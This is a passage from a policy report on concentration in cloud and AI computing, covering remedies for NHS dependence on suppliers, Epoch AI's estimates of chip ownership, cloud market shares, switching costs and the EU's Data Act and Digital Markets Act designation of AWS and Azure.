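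techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) argues that the EU risks treating nationality as a stand-in for trust. The British trade association estimates that shutting the UK out of the EU's plans could cost up to £22.34 billion over five years. The figure is the top of its range, and techUK speaks for firms that stand to lose sales. But the general point holds. A European supplier with careless security could endanger hospital records more than an American one with good security.

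The effort may also fail to achieve its aim, because ownership is hard to determine and can change. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom-of-information requests to show that Americans own more than a third of the companies backed by the British government's flagship AI fund. An American buyer can also acquire a company that was British when it received public money, unless the government blocks the sale.

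To limit costs, Feeney suggests setting security and privacy requirements according to how sensitive each system is. A hospital might need a supplier beyond the reach of foreign orders for its patient records but not for its canteen menu. The savings would be considerable, but governments would still have to resist classifying everything as sensitive, particularly when domestic suppliers ask them to.

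### Common ownership

Supporters of common ownership object to companies' power to decide what to build and what to charge, which a British company would still have if it replaced Palantir in the NHS. In *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), the British think tank Common Wealth complains that a few executives and politicians decide behind closed doors what technology society needs and how to use it. Changing suppliers or adopting open-source code would help, but Common Wealth thinks it matters more to give the public a say in which technologies to develop.

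Some of the people affected are not customers. Marciniak describes how data centres in London compete with new housing for scarce electricity, and builders have had to delay some homes. In Santiago, researchers have found conflicts over water between data centres and other users, and a Chilean court required one project to include climate effects in its environmental assessment. Lower prices and easier switching would give people waiting for a flat in west London no influence, because they have no cloud contract. Marciniak concludes that competition policy is necessary but has to come with public research capacity, a voice for workers and a proper means of appeal.

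Common Wealth proposes that like-minded governments jointly tax the large technology companies to recover some of the value they take from public data, knowledge and natural resources. The governments would use part of the money to jointly build an alternative to the American clouds. They would also direct public purchasing towards public benefit and set up an international body to choose research priorities democratically. *A roadmap to build a digital stack for people and the planet* (Rikap, Durand and colleagues, 2024) had already called for a public-led set of digital services, starting with computing infrastructure.

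Supporters of the digital commons put more weight on code that anyone may use and change. *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers* (Killock, 2026), written for the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, distinguishes buying proprietary British software from building a commons. The group wants government to lead the development of its own custom software and own the result, prefer open-source products, require systems to work together, and use competition policy in the cloud market. If the NHS owned the code of its scheduling tool and released it under an open licence, it could hire a different company to maintain the tool, and a Danish hospital could use it too.

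Sharing without central control works better for code than for computers. Any number of hospitals can run the same program at once, but a chip that is training one model cannot do anyone else's work at the same time. Someone therefore has to decide who uses a shared data centre first, and under public ownership that will be an official or a committee. Open licences ensure that nobody has this power over the software, but someone still has to allocate the computers.

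Public ownership raises the objection about state control. Common Wealth itself cites the documents leaked by Edward Snowden as evidence that American internet companies gave the National Security Agency access to their data for global surveillance. A government that owned the servers would not have to ask a company for access. The Open Rights Group's stated aim is that neither states nor corporations should use digital technology to restrict, monitor or control people, so it has as much reason to worry about a government cloud as about Amazon's. Joint ownership by several countries would make abuse by one of them harder, but it would also slow decisions, and any member could hold up the rest. Strong encryption could keep the operator from reading what it stores.

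Public ownership would also be expensive. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds each bring in more than $100 billion a year, according to Ramzanali, and that money pays for new data centres and the hundreds of services customers now expect. A public cloud would start without most of those customers or services. But this objection is much stronger for training the largest AI models than for running ordinary public services. A waiting-list tool needs a reliable data centre and a few dozen good programmers, and a government can afford both.

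The proposed tax already faces opposition. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and that talks over Britain's existing Digital Services Tax have stalled. Common Wealth's insistence on a joint tax is partly an answer to this threat, since imposing tariffs on twenty countries at once would cost the United States more. But those countries would first have to agree on the tax, and each would be tempted to stay out to avoid the tariffs. Common Wealth also concedes that a tax alone would not end the dependence.

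### Where the remedies conflict

Subsidising a national champion appeals to few people except those who fear foreign control. Supporters of market regulation object that the government would pick the winner and then have every reason to protect it, and supporters of common ownership that public money would build private power. If Britain spent heavily on a British rival to Amazon and required public bodies to use it, the NHS would be safer from an American sanctions order. But its supplier would have guaranteed customers and allies in government, so the NHS would need a regulator more than it did before.

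Easier switching has the opposite weakness. While the NHS can move only between American providers, portability gets it better prices but does little to reduce its exposure to American law. The Open Markets Institute argues that lock-in is a large part of why Europe has no major provider of its own, because customers stay with American providers even when European services are better priced. If so, switching rules would strengthen national control after a few years, once European providers had grown. But they would have to grow a great deal, and a government worried about the next sanctions dispute may not want to wait.

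The conflict is already visible in British policy. The government wants American companies to build data centres in Britain, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside the US-UK technology deal. Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) observe that ministers sideline competition policy when they think it might deter investors. Killock suspects that dependence leads to weaker enforcement, which then deepens the dependence. In *Bottleneck Britain*, the think tank IPPR asks the government to tell the CMA that lowering barriers for new competitors matters more than attracting investment from established ones. IPPR thinks the law is good enough and blames senior politicians for failing to back it.

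Some proposals fit more than one of these approaches. The Open Markets Institute would reserve a share of European public contracts for providers outside the dominant three, particularly European ones, that use open standards. This is in slight tension with its demand for equal treatment, although that duty would apply to sellers, not buyers. Clingendael wants Europe to strengthen its own technology companies and to prioritise open-source software in doing so, which the Open Rights Group could also support. But companies from any country can use open-source software. If a European government pays for a good program and releases it freely, Amazon can offer it as a service the following month.

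NHS England and ministers will have to make some of these choices when they look for Palantir's successor. If NHS England writes the tender as supporters of market regulation would like, any company can bid, as long as hospitals can take their data and tools elsewhere at a reasonable cost. An American firm with the best product could win, and so could Palantir. If ministers put national control first, they would exclude the American firm or mark down its bid, and perhaps accept a worse scheduling tool for some years. If they favour common ownership, the American firm could write the software, but the NHS would own the code and would need enough programmers of its own to judge the work.

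## How concentrated computing power is, and whether that will last

The company that replaces Palantir in the NHS around 2029 will need servers to run its software, and its choice of suppliers will depend on who owns the chips by then. New laws and public data centres would also take years to put in place, and the case for them is stronger if a few companies are likely to keep their lead than if the market is already opening up.

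### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Google had about 5 million, roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

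Nobody publishes a full list of chip owners, so Epoch AI roughly estimates the number of chips sold from chip makers' revenue and average prices, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how much of that comes from each company, and Epoch compares their estimates with what the companies say they spend on buildings and equipment. The estimates for Microsoft matched its spending, but the analysts' 11% share for Meta would have meant that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget, so Epoch raised it to about 13%. Epoch also allows for discounts of perhaps 5–10% for the biggest buyers, who therefore get slightly more chips per dollar.

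Epoch attributes all the chips that Google and Amazon design to the company that designed them, which makes a large difference to the result. The five companies own around 60% of the computing power of Nvidia chips, but Google also has almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own chips, called TPUs, and nobody else owned any TPUs in 2025. Part of the concentration therefore comes from Google designing a good chip and not selling it.

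Epoch's estimate attributes some data centres to one company even though outside investors hold part of them. About a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch cannot list in full, many of them neoclouds, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The unit, the H100-equivalent, measures a chip's top speed at one kind of arithmetic, but real performance varies with the task. Epoch also counts chips when the maker records the sale, so the total includes some that were still waiting for a building or a power connection. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million were.

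Smuggling adds more uncertainty to estimates of China's computing power than to estimates of the hyperscalers'. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. This may partly explain why Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the share of computing power that has landed in China since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. The smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so counting them would barely change the five companies' share.

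An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share of the total at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The exact share seems uncertain by several percentage points, but the increase is more reliable because both estimates show a rise of similar size over the same two years.

### Owners and users

The companies whose AI models people know best own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Google's and Meta's AI laboratories share their parents' chips with the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what each developer used in December 2025, with the range that Epoch considers 90% likely to contain the true figure:

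| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its rented data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how the company divides its chips, so DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI or much less.

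Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the computing power in operation in 2025, and that all five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used to run smaller developers' models, or to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram and Google. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, and its AI laboratory probably used less than half of them.

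Renting computing power leaves a developer exposed to its price. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A hospital or university that needs AI chips at short notice faces the same prices with much less bargaining power.

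### Sales of cloud services

Cloud revenue gives a second measure of concentration. It includes ordinary servers and databases as well as AI, and leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use. Meta does not appear in it because it has no cloud business. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), citing the market research firm Synergy Research Group, reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, while Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each.

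Published totals for the top three often differ by about four points because they describe different markets. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) reports that the three companies had 63% of all cloud infrastructure services, which include private clouds that a provider runs for a single customer, and 67% of the public cloud, where many customers share the provider's machines. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* applied the 67% to the whole market, although the individual shares it lists add up to 63%. Ramzanali's "two-thirds" matches the public cloud figure.

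Synergy's whole-market figures go back far enough to show a trend. The 2021 row comes from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* and the 2025 row from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

| Quarter | Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | $45bn | 33% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| Q3 2025 | $107bn | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
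| Q2 2026 | $143bn | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | $168bn | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

(The rounded shares for 2025 add up to 62%, but Synergy gives the total as 63%.)

The market almost quadrupled in five years while the top three's combined share hardly moved. Amazon lost share, but Google picked up most of it, and Amazon's cloud sales still grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Another research firm, Omdia, put Amazon's share at 32% for the third quarter of 2025, three points above Synergy's figure, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending hit $102.6 billion in Q3 2025*. A change of two or three points therefore means little unless both figures come from the same firm using the same definition.

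The top three providers' share of the public cloud has fallen further. It was 67% in the second quarter of 2026, down from the 72% that Synergy reported for the third quarter of 2022, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy*.

### Investments, orders and in-house chips

Market shares don't reflect that many of these companies invest in each other, buy from each other or sell each other's products. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, examined the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups. It found that 11 used Nvidia chips, 10 relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for infrastructure, and nine sold their models through those companies' cloud platforms.

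The cloud companies often obtained these positions by investing. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Amazon's customers got early access to Anthropic's models, though Anthropic told SOMO that the investment and the early access were separate agreements. When Microsoft invested in Mistral, Mistral had to commit to using Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave OpenAI computing power in return for the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. The original deal barred OpenAI from using other cloud providers, and a later version let OpenAI use them only when Microsoft turned the work down.

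These arrangements can limit which models customers can choose. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to search its historical archives, but it could pick only from the models on Amazon's platform because the EU institutions had a cloud contract with Amazon, according to research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties cited by SOMO.

SOMO counts a start-up as relying on a large company whether it trains everything on Microsoft's servers or rents a little extra capacity from Amazon. Reliance can also help a small developer, because selling through a cloud platform gives it customers it could not otherwise reach. The study describes 2025. By spring 2026, Epoch reports, OpenAI had signed contracts with Google and Amazon, and Amazon was selling OpenAI's models, which suggests that a developer with enough revenue can renegotiate.

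Three of the start-ups got computing power in other ways. Hugging Face trained its Bloom model on a French public supercomputer, Germany's Aleph Alpha built a modest data centre of its own, and Elon Musk's xAI built an enormous one in Memphis. SOMO concludes that such alternatives suit smaller projects or "start-ups owned by the world's richest man". Aleph Alpha later stopped pursuing large models because it could not see how to make money from them.

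Orders now bind AI developers and cloud companies more tightly than shareholdings do. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion. Such commitments reduce a builder's risk, but they also give the cloud company a stake in one customer's success. Omdia attributed part of Amazon's cloud growth in 2025 to Anthropic, so if Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would lose both an investment and a major customer.

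Chips designed in-house weaken Nvidia's position and may strengthen the cloud companies. SOMO puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at 80–95%. That figure probably leaves out most of Google's TPUs, because Google kept them instead of selling them. TPUs provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Amazon also makes its own chips in quantity, while Meta and Microsoft make far fewer, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon still buy many Nvidia chips, because cloud customers ask for them and because Google cannot get enough TPUs to fill its data centres.

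Nvidia has responded by investing in neoclouds, which Epoch interprets as an effort to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating its market. A cloud company that wants to compete with Amazon therefore has a powerful backer. But Nvidia's interest is in having many customers for its own chips, so a neocloud that also wanted to offer TPUs might get less support.

### Signs that the lead is shrinking

Newcomers are growing fast. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 and about 500,000 two years later. By the second quarter of 2026, Synergy counted nine neoclouds among the 40 largest cloud providers. In the third quarter, SpaceX, which had bought xAI, entered the top ten with 3% of the market, and Anthropic entered with 2%, the same share as CoreWeave.

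An early lead also protects a company less in this industry than in most. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new by the end. If the five companies began with 71% and bought only half of the new chips, their share would fall to 57% in 12 months. A railway company's tracks keep their value for decades, but hyperscalers have to keep buying a large share of new chips to hold their position.

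Hints of such a change appeared at the end of 2025. Nvidia told investors that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mostly from customers other than the hyperscalers, whose share of its data-centre revenue had slipped to slightly over half. That share excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips, so the five probably still took well over half of all new computing power.

Large developers have also begun to secure their own capacity. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) observes that AI laboratories "are becoming hyperscalers". Much of Anthropic's committed spending is for what it calls Anthropic Direct, infrastructure dedicated to its own use. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them, so Google no longer keeps every TPU. Broadcom expected to deliver about a gigawatt of them in 2026, which Epoch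 estimates to be roughly 600,000 chips.

### Reasons to expect it to hold

Some of the newcomers are less independent than one would guess from their market shares. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so part of what its customers pay goes to Amazon and Google. SpaceX's 3% amounts to about $5 billion a quarter. Epoch reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, or nearly $4 billion a quarter, to use its Memphis data centres, so SpaceX may owe its place in the top ten largely to one customer. Google also rents from SpaceX, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. These rentals are good business for the newcomers while chips are scarce, but if supply eased, Microsoft could let its contracts expire and use its own data centres first.

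Costs are the greater obstacle. Klein calculates that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double the average for 2009–2024. The hyperscalers can pay for much of this from their profits, although Epoch finds that their spending now takes most of those profits. The neoclouds borrow, and Blodget reports in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (2026) that CoreWeave and its rivals have tens of billions of dollars in debt, rising interest costs and collapsing share prices. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that "there will be consolidation".

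A fall in demand would hurt large technology companies and neoclouds differently. Blodget argues that Anthropic's growth had nearly stopped by September. Nolan puts its quarterly growth at 47%, down from 144%, which is still very rapid, and one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. If demand did fall, Google could use its spare chips to improve its search engine and advertising, while a neocloud would have empty data centres and interest to pay. The likeliest buyers of a failing neocloud's chips would include the large companies it had been competing with.

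Lock-in also lets a leader keep old customers even when new ones go elsewhere. The largest AI developers have signed multi-year contracts, and in April 2026 Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts. It also added CoreWeave as a supplier that month, but most of the added capacity came from companies it already used.

Concentration may also last with different companies at the top. According to Epoch, OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing threefold. If the two companies began with a fifth of the total and these rates held, they would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million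 in all of 2023.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change even sooner. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Patel reasons that the two companies will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Because each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work for the same electricity, he expects their half of the new chips to provide more computing power than all older chips. The forecast depends on both companies being able to pay for this capacity. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, about a sixth of what it had promised to spend. Epoch doubts that growth at this pace can continue for long without dramatic changes in the economy.

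A hospital might then have more companies to rent ordinary servers from, but still face two dominant buyers whenever it needed AI chips.

### Figures to watch

Epoch's ownership estimate for the end of 2026 will be the most direct evidence of whether this concentration will last. If the hyperscalers' share is below 63%, its level in early 2024, their gains will have been temporary. Anthropic's purchase of TPUs will not cause such a fall unless many other buyers do the same. Its 600,000 chips have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, which is more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025, but they will be about 2% of the world's stock if that stock triples again.

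To show that concentration in the cloud market is falling, the top three companies' combined share would have to drop clearly below the 61–63% range it has held in Synergy's autumn figures since 2021, and stay there for a year or so. The newcomers' finances matter as much as their market shares. If CoreWeave and its rivals earn a growing part of their revenue from ordinary businesses, and can refinance their loans when they fall due, they are likely to survive a downturn. If most of their revenue still comes from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, they are closer to subcontractors than competitors.

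Rental prices will show whether smaller customers are benefiting from the larger number of providers. Epoch found that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI bought up capacity. If the extra cost of renting at short notice disappears while demand keeps growing, supply has caught up and a smaller customer such as a hospital can bargain, but if it persists, the larger number of providers has not yet given such customers much choice.

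## Why cloud customers rarely switch, and what rules can change

More choice of providers helps only customers who can switch, and in Britain very few do. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, investigated the cloud market for almost two years after Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred it in October 2023. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that competition is "not working well". Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider, according to an account of the findings by the law firm Mills & Reeve. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, says switching is especially rare among smaller businesses.

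A low switching rate could mean that customers are content, or that obstacles keep them from leaving. *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (Data Centre Review, 2025) reported that British spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020 and reached £10.5 billion in 2024, so most customers evidently found the services worth paying for. But the CMA also found obstacles to switching between providers. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, it wrote that these tie customers to a first choice "which may not reflect their evolving needs". For example, a hospital trust that chose a provider in 2018 to host its website may still be using it in 2027, when it wants an AI system to help read scans.

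### What keeps customers where they are

Cloud providers have usually let customers bring data in free and charged them an "egress fee" to take it out. Hogg and Bulla (2026), researchers at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, note in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that these fees have fallen only modestly while the cost of bandwidth has fallen sharply. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all began to exempt customers who were leaving, partly in anticipation of EU law, but the exemption is narrow. Amazon, for example, waives the fee only for customers who leave its cloud entirely. Hogg and Bulla object that companies usually move only the parts of their systems that would gain from a rival's tools, and move them slowly to avoid interruptions, so many moves don't qualify.

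A provider's own ready-made services are a bigger obstacle to switching, because code written for them does not run elsewhere. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) gives the example of an online shop that stores its product photographs in the cloud. Each upload starts a small program that makes thumbnails and updates the catalogue. The owner could copy every photograph to a second provider, but nothing there would start the program or give it permission to open the pictures. Amazon and Microsoft also describe an event such as "new photograph uploaded" in different formats. Microsoft recommends an open format, which saves some translation, but the shop would still have to rebuild its permissions and error handling. A hospital may have hundreds of such connections, and after a move it would have to check that each one was safe for patients.

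Customers can reduce this problem by building on open-source programs such as Spark, which run on any large cloud, but this takes more work. The provider's own service comes ready to use and the provider's engineers fix it, whereas the hospital has to maintain its own copy of Spark. A small team may reasonably choose the provider's service even though it makes switching harder.

Cloud providers offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain sum, and these discounts make it expensive to move even part of the work elsewhere. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* accepts that the discounts save customers money, but finds that their structure can encourage customers to keep all or most of their work with one provider.

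Suppose a company uses Amazon or Microsoft cloud services with a list price of $2.5 million a year and gets a 20% discount for committing to spend $2 million, which is exactly its discounted bill. A rival wants to take over a part that costs $800,000 after the discount. If the company moves that part, it misses its commitment and pays the full list price, $1.5 million, for the rest. The rival must therefore charge less than $500,000 to save the company any money. If the contract instead makes the customer pay any shortfall, the rival cannot win the work at any price until the commitment ends.

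Hogg and Bulla describe a version of this that affects independent software companies. The large providers run marketplaces for other firms' programs and offer bigger discounts to customers who buy more there. A hospital that buys its rota software through Amazon's marketplace gets a better price but then has one more reason to stay with Amazon.

Software licences can make a rival's cloud more expensive even for a customer who could easily switch. Companies can run Microsoft's Windows Server, an operating system, and SQL Server, a database program, on any large cloud, but both cost significantly more on clouds other than Microsoft's. Hogg and Bulla say that customers on rival clouds also get more limited security updates. A hospital with its records in SQL Server would pay the extra every year after moving to Amazon, and would face it again when choosing where to put its next project. *Clouded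 Judgment* (2026), an issue brief by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), opposes the EU's decision to regulate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers, but calls Microsoft's licensing terms the best-supported concern on record.

The effect of staff skills on switching is harder to estimate. An engineer who has spent five years on Amazon's cloud knows its permission system, billing and common failures, and would be slower and make more mistakes on Microsoft's for some months. Employers also recruit people who know their existing system, so their staff become more specialised over time. No contract causes this, and regulators can do little except encourage providers to make their services more alike.

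### What a move costs

Regulators first concentrated on transfer fees, which are easy to see on a bill and easy to ban. How much a ban would change depends on how large the fees are compared with the other costs of moving. The table shows two imaginary customers who each pay $0.05 per gigabyte they transfer out and $15,000 a month for an engineer.

| | Company with a lot of its own software | Archive of scans or film |
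|---|---|---|
| Data to move | 500 terabytes | 5,000 terabytes |
| Transfer fee | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Engineers | 10 for six months | 2 for two months |
| Engineers' pay | $900,000 | $60,000 |
| Fee as share of the total | 3% | 81% |

Abolishing the transfer fee would change very little for the software company, even less than the table suggests, because the company would also have to run both systems while it tested the new one. Suppose it spends $2.5 million a year on cloud services and keeps paying its old provider for three extra months. That adds $625,000 and brings the cost of moving to $1.55 million. If the new provider is 20% cheaper, the company saves $500,000 a year and recovers its costs in a little over three years. Abolishing the transfer fee would shorten that by 18 days, while cutting the engineers' work by a third with better tools would shorten it by seven months.

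These assumptions are consistent with a report prepared for the European Commission, cited by Hogg and Bulla, which put one-off transfer costs at less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. In the example, they come to exactly 1%. AI coding tools may reduce the largest item, the engineers' bill, but even if they cut it to $300,000, the transfer fee would be only 8% of the remaining cost, excluding the cost of running both systems.

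The archive, by contrast, has little software to rewrite, so the transfer fee is most of the cost of moving. If the fee were abolished, a move that was hard to justify would become affordable. Hospitals with stores of old scans, film studios and some research laboratories are in the same position.

Fees also matter more to customers who want to use two providers at once, because they pay them repeatedly. A life science company that stores its data with Amazon and sends 500 terabytes to Microsoft every month for analysis would pay $300,000 a year at the same price. Hogg and Bulla are right that waiving exit fees does little for most companies that want to leave. Their argument is weaker for a company that wants to stay with Amazon and buy one better service elsewhere, because the waiver only covers customers who leave.

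Oracle told the CMA that the law may also prevent government agencies from accepting a short-term loss on switching in return for a long-term gain, according to the CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement*. Oracle wants to win those customers, so it has an interest in the claim. But even if the law allows it, a hospital with a one-year budget would find it hard to spend $1.55 million now to save money from the fourth year.

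### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules took effect in September 2025, applies to cloud providers of every size. Providers must remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to leaving. A customer needs to give no more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, though the customer can ask for longer. The software company in the example would have to ask for more time, because its engineers need six months.

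How much help the old provider must give depends on the service. For rented servers and storage, GeekRadar explains, the old provider must take reasonable steps to ensure that the customer gets materially comparable results from the functions that both providers offer. For other services, such as ready-made databases and finished applications, its main duties are to provide open interfaces and let customers take their data away. Customers therefore get the least help with the services that usually require the most rewriting to switch. The law's drafters made this distinction because rented servers are much the same everywhere, but a provider cannot reasonably guarantee that a competitor's database will behave like its own.

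The Act also phases out switching charges. Providers may charge no more than their costs until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. The ban covers transfer fees for customers who are switching, but not their ordinary bills during the move, penalties for ending a contract early or the cost of their own engineers.

For the software company, the ban removes $25,000 from a cost of $1.55 million, and the company already owed none of that $25,000 if it was leaving Amazon entirely. The ban still improves on the voluntary exemptions of 2024, because providers cannot withdraw it and it binds smaller providers too. The Act also defines switching as a change from one service to another, so a company that moves only its database should benefit without having to leave its provider altogether. When a customer uses two providers at once, the old one may still charge for transfers, but only at cost.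 If Hogg and Bulla are right that the providers have charged a high markup, this limit could be worth more to the life science company than free exit.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the Act in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would exempt many services tailored to one customer, and many services from smaller providers, from most of the switching duties if the contract dated from before 12 September 2025. The ban on switching charges would stay, and on 9 December 2026 GeekRadar still gave 12 January as its date. The exception for tailored services may matter most to public bodies, which often buy software adapted to their needs and keep it for a decade.

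### The Digital Markets Act

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It disagreed with Amazon's argument that the Data Act made further rules unnecessary.

Most gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) qualify by meeting size thresholds, which Kirkwood (2026) sets out in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. The company must have had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. Amazon and Microsoft are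 easily large enough, but their cloud services did not meet the user thresholds. The two companies sell these services mostly to organisations, under contracts that make individual users hard to count. A patient who books an appointment on a hospital website may be using Amazon's servers, but has no account with Amazon and does not count as its user.

The Act also lets the Commission investigate a service that misses the thresholds and weigh evidence such as size, lock-in and switching costs. The Commission must then prove, without relying on the thresholds, that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that the service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and that its position is entrenched and durable. The Commission had used this route once before, in April 2024, for iPadOS, the operating system on Apple's tablets. ICLE points out that this was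 an easier case because Apple had about eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users.

In the cloud case, the Commission relied on Amazon's and Microsoft's nearly two decades as market leaders and on proprietary features that make it difficult for customers to leave. It also found that the companies' heavy investment in AI reinforces customers' dependence. The Dutch competition authority worked with the Commission on the investigation, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

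Both companies have until June 2027 to comply. They must also report to the Commission on what they have done and publish a summary, which customers can check against their own experience. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Amazon's turnover includes its shopping business, so its largest possible fine is far bigger than it would be if based on cloud revenue alone.

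Kirkwood identifies two articles that clearly bear on switching. Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper to restrict users from switching between the software and services they reach through its platform, which might help a company that wants to keep its servers with Amazon and use someone else's database. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time data portability, so customers can keep an up-to-date copy of their data with a second provider. A gatekeeper also may not set disproportionate conditions for ending a contract, or use the data that business customers generate on its service to compete with those customers.

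Few of the other articles have much to do with the cloud, because lawmakers had app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. A ban on placing one's own products first in search results, for example, matters little to a company that rents out servers.

Even the Act's useful articles leave some doubt about which customers they cover. Article 6(9) gives end users a right to portable data, but the Act treats a customer who uses a platform to supply goods or services to others as a business user. A factory that keeps its accounts on Azure may well be an end user, while an online shop on the same servers is a business user, with a separate right of access to its data. Amazon complained of this kind of uncertainty, arguing that nobody could tell which duties applied to whom.

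Microsoft's licences show a more serious gap. Article 5(8) bars a gatekeeper from requiring customers of one of its main platform services to sign up for another. Charging more for SQL Server on Amazon's cloud does not require customers to sign up for another service, and database software is not on the Act's list of platform services.

The Commission knows that the Act fits the cloud poorly. On the day it opened the two cases, it began a third investigation, into whether the Act's duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud. The report is due around May 2027, a few weeks before the companies' deadline, and could lead the Commission to update the duties. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that cloud providers may later have to make their services work with others (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Amazon and Microsoft will therefore finish most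 of their compliance work before they know whether the duties will change.

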